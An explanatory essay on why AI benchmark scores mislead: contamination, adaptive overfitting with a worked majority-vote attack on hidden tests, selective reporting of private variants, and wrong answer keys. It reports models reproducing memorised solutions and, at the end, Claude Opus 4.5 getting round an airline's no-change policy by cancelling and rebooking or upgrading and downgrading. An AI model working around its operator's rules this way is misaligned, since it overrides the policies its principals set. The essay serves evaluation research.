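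Test makers can help by adding a canary string, a unique run of characters that tells developers to filter out any document containing it. This works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the questions copy the string too. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce a canary string, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Google chooses to filter for the text of the questions instead, and a Google employee argued in the comments that this is stricter, because it can catch a question that has lost its string. Anthropic does filter for canary strings, so it is unclear how one got into Opus 4.5. (Blog posts about AI testing sometimes include the string as well, so a model that knows it has not necessarily seen the questions.)

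Another defence is to use only questions written after the model's training data ends. These questions expire quickly, because the next model's data will end later. Opus 4.6 learned from web pages up to May 2025, three months after students sat the 2025 AIME, and Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the model's score of 99.8% on that exam. The May 2025 cutoff also applies only to the public web pages, and the training data included material from contractors and users.

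Encrypting the question file stops web crawlers from collecting readable text. But researchers need the decryption key to run the test, so test makers often publish it with the file. If even one person then posts a readable copy, crawlers can collect the questions.

With a private split, the test makers publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can see what the test is like, but they can't check the private questions for mistakes. A developer can still overfit to those questions by watching its scores.

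Generating new questions for each test avoids having to keep a file of questions secret for years. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) publishes a program that makes new engineering problems by randomly changing the numbers in public ones. Whoever runs the test keeps only the program's random seed secret, so anyone can inspect how the problems are made without learning what they will be. However, a developer can run the same program with other seeds to produce unlimited practice material. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) build a new test every six months from recent scientific papers, for example by shuffling sentences and asking the model to restore their order. The content is new each time, but reordering sentences is a rather narrow skill.

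### Comparing public and private questions

If a model has memorised public questions, it should do worse on private questions of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this on GSM8k, a popular public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, called the set GSM1k, and kept it private.

A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if the new problems were harder, so most of the work went into matching the two sets. The writers saw GSM8k examples and aimed for the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the answers in the two sets were similar in size. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one in 21.8% of attempts, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models too old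 to have seen GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, did consistently worse on the new problems. The largest drop was 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper and 13 in the first. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have bigger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had also learned some arithmetic.

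More recent evidence also suggests that leading models gain little from memorising particular questions. Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv questions to change the answers, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. The new versions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memory but probably not a large one. Anthropic also had a model flag SWE-bench solutions that looked memorised. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by roughly 10 to 24 points, depending on the version of the benchmark, and removing the flagged tasks (8% to 15% of each version) narrowed that lead by at most 3.5 points. The company left MMMU-Pro out of its results because it couldn't write equivalent versions of most of the questions.

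Memorisation still shows in individual answers. On one AIME question, Opus 4.5 made a mistake near the end and was left with 27,903 + 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the AIME question.

GIM has 615 public questions and 205 private ones. Patel and colleagues scored 47 configurations (a configuration is a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons) on each part, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97. All 820 questions were still private when the models took the test, so the correlation shows only that the two parts measure nearly the same thing, not that publishing questions does no harm.

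The comparison of public and held-out scores is a useful baseline for later models, which may have trained on the public part. The median difference between a configuration's two scores was 0.13, on a leaderboard whose scores span about 3. About one configuration in twenty differed by 0.45 or more without any leak, so a small leak would be hard to notice. A high correlation between the two scores in future would not rule out a leak, because the correlation would stay the same if publication raised every model's public score by the same amount.

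Even a perfectly matched private set can detect only one kind of contamination. Let *a* be a model's score without contamination and *m* its gain from memorising particular public questions. Let *g* be its gain from training on copies or variants, as far as this helps equally with every question in the benchmark. Then

$$\text{public} - \text{private} = (a + m + g) - (a + g) = m$$

and *g* cancels out. This is roughly what happened when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the MuSR questions. Accuracy rose from 66% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other half. Someone who compared the halves would have found a gap of 0.6 points and missed a rise of more than 20. On MBPP, by contrast, the same treatment left a gap of 14 points, because most of the gain came from memory.

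Light contamination can also produce the hidden gain. In another experiment, 500 of 10,000 training examples were rewritten MuSR questions, with four versions of each question. The researchers based this rate on what they had found for MBPP. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without those examples. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the comparison model got worse. The dispute described above is over whether to call this contamination or practice, and a public–private gap can't settle it.

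The gap also disappears if the private questions leak, since the model can then memorise both parts.

### Who can see a sealed test

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of difficult mathematics, led to a dispute over access in January 2025. OpenAI had recently announced that its o3 model scored about 25% on it. Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a withheld subset. A contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI lab was providing funding, and it had not named the lab.

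OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, and one contributor asked how anyone could check. Other critics pointed out that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test successive versions of a model on them and keep whatever raised the score. In one statement, Epoch described the withheld subset as a safeguard already in place, but its lead mathematician wrote that it was still in development. The mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

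FrontierMath's problems were hidden from the public, but OpenAI, whose score had attracted attention, had access to all but a withheld subset. Only that subset could serve as a sealed test for OpenAI's models. The whole benchmark was sealed for a developer with no access to the problems, so two companies could report the same score with very different protection against contamination.

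## How repeated scoring wears out a hidden test

OpenAI could have tested successive versions of a model on FrontierMath and kept the best one without seeing the problems, as long as someone returned the scores. That version's lead would come partly from ability and partly from luck on those particular problems, and the lucky part would disappear on new ones. Researchers use the term adaptive overfitting for gains that come from repeatedly choosing systems by their scores on a test set and that do not carry over to new problems.

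### Choosing systems before and after seeing scores

The margin of error given earlier was for one system, fixed in advance. If an evaluator scores *k* systems, the chance that at least one score is badly off is at most *k* times the chance for a single system. The margin that covers all of them is therefore

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

On a test of 10,000 items, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.4 points for one system and 2.2 points for 400 systems at once. For *k* systems and *n* items, the margin is of order √(log *k* / *n*). It grows so slowly with *k* that developers could score thousands of systems on one hidden test, as long as they settled on all of them before seeing any results.

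Developers usually look at a score, change something and submit again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that the error can then reach order √(*k* / *n*), and they did it by describing an attack. Here is a version with coins. The test has 10,000 yes-or-no items, and the answer to each was decided by a coin flip, so no system can be right about new items more than 50% of the time. A developer who knows nothing about the items proceeds as follows:

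1. Submit 400 lists of random answers. Each scores close to 50%, typically missing it by about half a point.
2. Reverse every list that scored below half. A list with 49.6% right becomes a list with 50.4% right.
3. For each item, take the majority answer across the 400 lists, and submit the result.

After the reversals, the lists are right 50.4% of the time on average, so each one gives a very weak hint about every item, and the vote combines these hints. Right votes outnumber wrong ones by only about 3 per item on average, and chance moves that difference by about 20 in either direction, but the majority is still right on about 56% of the items. The vote's accuracy on new items is still 50%.

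| Random lists submitted | Margin if all systems were fixed in advance | Inflation from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 12.5 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 28.8 points |

(Blum and Hardt's attacker throws away the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would give about 54.5% with 400 lists.)

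The formula for fixed systems fails because the final list did not exist until the scores came back. Each score decided whether to reverse one list, so the developer could have ended up with any of 2⁴⁰⁰ final lists. Replacing *k* with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the formula gives a margin of about 12 points, which is wide enough to cover the result. Because the logarithm of 2⁴⁰⁰ is proportional to 400, the margin now depends on *k* itself rather than on its logarithm.

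Hiding the questions doesn't prevent the attack. Instead of a list, the developer can submit a program that turns the text of any question into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no, and later submit one that takes the vote of 400 such programs. Rounding the scores to whole percentages doesn't prevent it either. About two thirds of the lists would score exactly 50%. The developer could discard those, and the vote among the rest would score about 57%.

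### Releasing less information

An evaluator who wants to reuse a test can limit what each score gives away. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout, in which developers never query the hidden items directly. They go through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The developer computes a system's score on the training data, which is open to everyone.
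2. The algorithm computes the score on the hidden items and compares the two.
3. If the gap is smaller than a threshold, such as four points plus or minus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the hidden score with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

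The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here it keeps any single test item from having much influence on an answer. The number of questions a developer may ask can then grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the gap exceeds the threshold only a limited number of times. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives this limit as the number of safe uses, which grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden items.

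To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, this classifier scored over 63% on the hidden examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

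The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. With the proof's settings, keeping 400 answers within five points of the truth would take more than six million hidden items, even with a budget of one. Language models also have no shared training set to supply the score in step 1. But the theorem allows any source for that first estimate, so an evaluator could probably use the score on a benchmark's public questions and report only whether the private score is close to it.

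Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for leaderboards. It records the competitor's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded, and it becomes the one to beat. Otherwise the Ladder shows the old best again. The attacker in the coin example would no longer learn whether each list scored above or below half. Even with a margin of zero, we would expect only six or seven of 400 random lists to set a new record, and a vote among so few would help the attacker very little.

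The proof counts the systems that a competitor might end up submitting, as in the calculation with 2⁴⁰⁰. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there is room for only so many improvements larger than the margin, and every other response is the same repeated number. This leaves far fewer possible histories. Blum and Hardt show that the error of the best published score is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

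For 10,000 items this expression is 0.115 with 400 submissions and 0.132 with a million. The guarantee is weak for a test of that size, but it hardly gets worse as submissions increase. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can bring the error below order √(log *k* / *n*), which leaves some room for improvement.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so they made a version that sets the margin from how much two submissions' results differ across items. They ran 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating contest through this version and got almost the same leaderboard as the organisers had. The contest had seen little overfitting, so its ranking had little need of protection, and the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable.

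A competitor can also defeat the Ladder more easily by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that keeps one record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so it doesn't rely on competitors using a single account.

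### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By these calculations, ImageNet scores should have become unreliable, because researchers had spent most of a decade comparing their programs on the same public images, with no Ladder and no limit on attempts. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test to check, and reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new photographs from Flickr, which the original makers had also used, and from a similar period. They then paid online workers to pick out the images that showed each category, keeping as close as they could to the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories of tiny images.

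Every program did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation can't explain the ImageNet drops, because it amounts to about one point with 10,000 new images.

The drop looked like adaptive overfitting, but the pattern was wrong. If researchers had been fitting their programs to the old images, the latest programs should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of selection. They lost slightly less than the older ones. On ImageNet the results lay close to the line

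$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

so an improvement from 60% to 80% on the old images corresponded to one from about 46% to 69% on the new. The order of the programs barely changed. Those in first and fourth place on the old images came third and first on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded the share of workers who picked each image, and they built three new test sets with different average shares. All the images were correctly labelled. On the set closest to the original, with an average share of 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower with a share of 85% and 2.1 points higher with 93%. Most leaderboard readers would never hear how the images were cleaned up, yet that choice moved scores by 14 points. That is about the whole range between the weakest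 and strongest programs they tested, excluding the very oldest designs.

The study can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every program's score on new images by the same amount, because that would not change the ranking or the slope. To detect it, researchers would need new images drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Overfitting on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, had been collecting such data for years. It randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the competition. Their private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. In 2019 Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two sets of scores across 120 competitions and looked most closely at the 34 that measured plain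 accuracy. Each had at least 1,000 submissions.

In all but one of the 34 competitions, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one. The exception had a split that was not truly random. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two more competitions had large gaps between public and private accuracy. One had a public test set of only 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Elsewhere the gaps were typically under one percentage point. They were often larger than chance would produce, especially for the top submissions, so there may well have been some overfitting, but too little to matter for most purposes.

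Repeated scoring is more of a problem for small tests. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analysed his own entry to a Kaggle competition whose public leaderboard used only 103 images. Late in the competition, he made 20 small corrections guided by public scores. Nine of them moved the private score in the same direction as the public one, about as many as chance would give. A correction for stretched pixels, which had a physical justification, improved both scores. This is only one person's entry, but the result is what the theory would suggest for such a small test.

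### Why practice has been kinder

The worst case requires someone to combine random guesses on purpose. People who want to build a good image classifier train it on images, and making real progress that way is usually easier than extracting the answers from the leaderboard.

Competitors may also follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher is in effect running their algorithm when using the test only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best, ignoring small differences.

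Another explanation is that the systems are too similar for luck to separate their scores much. Recht and colleagues found that the neural networks in their study made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. If two equally accurate systems differ on only 2% of 10,000 items, with one right and the other wrong, chance typically separates their scores by about 0.14 points, so choosing the luckier system gains very little. For two lists of random guesses, the typical gap is 0.7 points. Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for preferring either of these last two explanations.

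None of this is a guarantee. It depends on how people behaved and on what they built, and both could change.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, has since written a book about benchmarks. Quanta Magazine interviewed him about it in October 2026 and quotes him describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". The field advanced even though researchers put test sets online for everyone to use, against statisticians' advice to lock them away.

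Hardt's explanation, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which he wrote ahead of the book, is that the rankings were sound even though the scores were not. Accuracy changes even between similar datasets, but models tend to keep the same order. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

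This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to find better methods. It is less useful for deciding whether the best system is good enough for a job, because that depends on the score.

Hardt does not extend the defence to language models. Their benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and he notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top. This can easily happen if the benchmark averages each model's rank across tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, B's are 2, 2 and 1, and A wins with the lower average. Now add two models that are worse than both on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third. B's ranks are unchanged, but A drops to fourth on the third task. A's ranks now add up to 6 and B's to 5, so B wins.

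### Choosing among private variants

Commercial competition has also changed how people use leaderboards. Chatbot Arena is hard to memorise because its prompts change. But according to *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented that companies had tested up to 27 private variants of a model there before making one public, and had disclosed only the best-scoring version.

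If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score). This would be true even if the company had prepared every variant in advance, and the inflation could be worse if it used early results to design later variants. The variants probably differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be real, but the public couldn't tell how much.

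This also weakens the case for rankings. On ImageNet everyone could test as often as they liked, but if one company tries 27 variants in private and another submits a single model, the first benefits more from luck and can overtake a slightly better rival. The Ladder would not help if each variant counted as a separate competitor, because this is the same problem as multiple accounts.

Secrecy does not stop any of this, because a company can pick its highest-scoring variant without seeing a question. Cruz and Aji likewise argue that developers still have reason to experiment privately and publish selectively when a benchmark is closed. Evaluators could require companies to disclose every variant they tested, or they could score the chosen variant again on new items and discard the results that led to its selection, as Kaggle does with its private split. Cruz and Aji propose that developers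 commit to one system before the test.

### Preparing for a known format

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on the kind of task that a test contains, even if they have none of its items. Researchers call this training on the test task. A company that knows a test will consist of four-option science questions can write or buy thousands of similar questions. The training on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles described earlier is an example, which the company disclosed.

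Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. Suppose model A scores 70% after heavy preparation and model B scores 65% with none. If B would reach 78% with the same preparation, the ranking is backwards for anyone who wants the more capable model. In the article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he proposes giving every model the same preparation by briefly training each one on the same examples of the task before the test.

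This requires access to the models that many companies don't give outsiders. It also changes what the test measures. A customer who will use A and B as sold, without further training, may care more about the 70% and the 65%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, teaching material on evaluation, explains why secrecy fails here by distinguishing between hiding a test's items and hiding the distribution they come from. Most sealed tests hide only the items. The Ladder and the reusable holdout protect the items. Replacing the items regularly also protects them, but developers who know the distribution can still exploit the test. Truong and colleagues' advice to publish a test's design has a drawback, because developers can learn from the design what to practise.

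For now, developers seem to have an easier job than benchmark makers. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

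## Answer keys that are wrong, too narrow or outdone

Premise 2 of the argument about blind spots was that a fixed test credits only answers that its scoring rule recognises. Several groups have recently reread the questions in well-known benchmarks to count how often good answers get a zero.

A good answer can get a zero for three reasons:

- The key is wrong. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives an example from a coding benchmark built from real software projects. One project had an "is not one of" operator. The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return true, but the test accepts only false. The project's programmers had made a mistake and later fixed it, and the benchmark still uses the tests from before the fix.
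- The key is right but too narrow, so it rejects other correct answers. A program might print exactly the right content and fail because the reference output ends with a line break.
- The answer outdoes the key. It is better than the reference answer, or it solves the problem in a way that the designers did not foresee. A proof of an open problem would be the extreme case, since nobody could have written the key.

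A narrow key and a vague question are often the same defect. A key that requires a line break at the end of an answer, for example, would be fair if the question had specified one. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a tool for finding defects in benchmarks for agents. When the instructions or the reference answer could equally be at fault, the tool attributes the defect to the instructions. Counts of "wrong keys" therefore depend partly on how auditors classify their findings.

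(Tests can also err in the other direction and pass bad answers.)

### What bad keys do to a score

Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key and *s* a system's accuracy on the sound items. On the faulty items, let *r* be how often the system gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,s + e\,r$$

A perfect system answers every sound item correctly (*s* = 1) and matches none of the wrong keys (*r* = 0), so it scores 1 − *e*, or 90% if 10% of the keys are wrong. A system that answers 95% of the sound items correctly and matches half of the wrong keys scores higher, at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%.

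This could easily happen with language models, because they learn from the same textbooks and websites as the people who write the questions. A common misconception can end up in both the key and the model. A model that has memorised the key has an *r* close to 1, so it gets full marks for false answers.

When a key is too narrow, *r* is the chance that a system's correct answer takes the form the key accepts. A perfect system then scores between 1 − *e* and 1, depending on luck or how conventional its answers are.

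As with blind spots, adding more questions from the same authors only narrows the margin of error around a wrong figure.

### Why hard tests collect bad keys

Tests meant to be difficult often include only questions that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because even a model that knows the right answer fails them.

Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, that 5% of the keys are wrong, and that the models used as a filter solve 80% of the sound questions. They fail 190 of the 950 sound questions. They also fail all 50 faulty ones, assuming they never make the same mistake as the author. The designers keep 240 questions, of which 50, or 21%, have a bad key. In general, the share of bad keys among the questions kept is

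$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

and it rises quickly as the models improve:

| Sound questions the models solve | Bad keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

The formula also applies to unfiltered tests. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are bad and a model solves 95% of the sound questions, about half of its failures come from bad keys. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the questions that the best models still get wrong.

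### SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench gives the model a real bug report and the project's code as it was before the fix. The answer key is a set of the project's own test programs, which the model never sees. Some fail until the bug is fixed, and the others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks.

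OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description had not mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

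The tests are too narrow in a task from the code-checking program Pylint. According to the bug report, diagrams should show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests load it by name. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests check anything. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed at once, but the task description mentions only one of them.

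The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model kept failing them. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. The audit provides little evidence about the other 362 tasks. Their tests accept at least one solution, since o3 kept passing them, but they may also accept wrong ones.

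If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and it seems to have solved at least some of them from memory. One task, from the website-building toolkit Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. An engineer who had never seen the fix would have had no reason to choose that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1, which is in Django's published release notes.

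On a fair test, a model that remembers the fix has an advantage, but it might have solved the problem anyway. When the test depends on a name that the task doesn't state, remembering the fix can decide whether the model passes. In the formula, *r* is close to 0 for a system with clean training data and close to 1 for a contaminated one, so flawed tasks reward contamination more than sound ones do.

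OpenAI then looked for such memorization more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had been given the official fix and could have leaked details, another model checked the conversations for leaks and staff reviewed the strongest cases.

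None of this shows how many points came from memorised solutions. Anthropic's newer model kept most of its lead when the company removed apparently memorised solutions from the comparison described earlier. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and judged the replacement much worse than the original, mainly because its tests were too lenient. For example, one task asks for a way to register on a website with an invitation but no email address, yet every test supplies an email address.

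OpenAI eventually audited the benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each flagged task and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

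The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high for such a flawed test. The engineers considered leniency the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. In about another 25%, the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%, so some models must have passed tasks that many correct solutions fail. They may have guessed the missing details, remembered them or looked them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

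VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a third audit, in which the company Datacurve found that the benchmark's tests gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark at the time, and a share of attempts isn't directly comparable with a share of tasks. Still, three groups with different motives all found serious problems.

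OpenAI blames the way both benchmarks were created. Programmers on open-source projects write tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the bug report leaves out. They have no reason to allow for solutions that nobody on the project is proposing. Taking tasks from real work, which earlier looked like the best answer to premise 1, therefore creates a problem under premise 2. The tasks are realistic, but the programmers didn't write their tests to serve as answer keys.

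### Wrong answers in expert exams

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems specifically to test AI. A model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, so a correct answer is unlikely to be rejected for its form. Most of the benchmark's faults are errors rather than overly narrow answer keys.

For a long time Epoch AI believed its FrontierMath benchmark had few errors. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and had people check everything thoroughly. The final count was higher, as Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected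 problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350.

A few errors had come to light earlier because models got the right answer. Epoch found errors in two of the hardest problems, known as Tier 4, while testing versions of GPT-5.2. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro should have had credit for both. Tier 4 has only 48 private problems, so two are worth about four percentage points.

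Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the corrections, while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3. In the original version of those tiers, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty. If all of those errors were fatal and no model shared them, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's score on that version as 50%. Most readers would have thought the model was halfway to the top of the scale, when it may have been close to the highest achievable score.

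Humanity's Last Exam should have an even worse problem, given how its organisers chose the questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Subject experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several leading models attempted each question eight times as a further check. Only 668 items passed without changes. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the faulty items that seemed repairable, and a third group made the final choice. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are classed as uncertain because settling them would take outside references, unusual assumptions or expertise that the reviewers lacked.

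Not all 1,143 keys were wrong, since many revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't scored. Zhai and colleagues found that models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the text-only items whose question or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 14% to 52%. Scores on the whole text-only exam rose by about 8 to 12 points. Comparing the two gains suggests that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the question or the answer. In a 2025 analysis that Zhai and colleagues cite, the outside reviewer Andrew White had already estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

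The repaired questions were also easier than the others. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 29% of the corrected exam as a whole, and the other models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. One possible reason is that the filter let in some fairly ordinary questions because their keys were wrong. Another is that Zhai and colleagues repaired only questions whose answers experts could reliably settle, and those are probably easier to begin with.

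Some of the errors are clear. One key gave damage to the reticular formation as the cause of complete paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye, but that nerve's cells are in the midbrain. Others are debatable. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. The question is how often drafts are accepted when both are the same model. The original key gave a rate below 1, because chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has seen the lower rate on real hardware might now be marked wrong.

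The repairs may also favour the models somewhat. Experts made the decisions, but the reviewers used models' answers to find suspicious keys and suggest replacements, so some of the 30 to 40 points could come from keys being changed towards what models tend to say. Zhai and colleagues all work at Alibaba, which makes two of the eight models they tested. They published detailed scores for only one of the two, and its gain was not unusually large.

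The seven models with published scores ranked in the same order on the corrected exam as before, except that one tie was broken. FrontierMath's rankings barely changed either. Bad keys of this kind lower every strong model's score by roughly the same number of points, so they distort the scores much more than the order. They also make models look overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence counts as a confident error when the key marks it wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its measured accuracy) on the faulty items dropped from 63 to 28 after the repairs.

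### The airline case

In the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, one model acts as a customer service agent and another plays the customer. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings. Some customers ask for a change anyway, and the grading rubric gives the agent credit only for refusing.

Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card. The rubric counted both as failures. In some runs, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". In others, it used the policy's separate rules for cabins, which let basic economy passengers change cabin and let passengers in higher cabins change flights. It upgraded the customer, changed the flight and, in some cases, downgraded the customer again. The model's reasoning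 included the words "This is heartbreaking" when one customer needed to travel on different dates after a death in the family.

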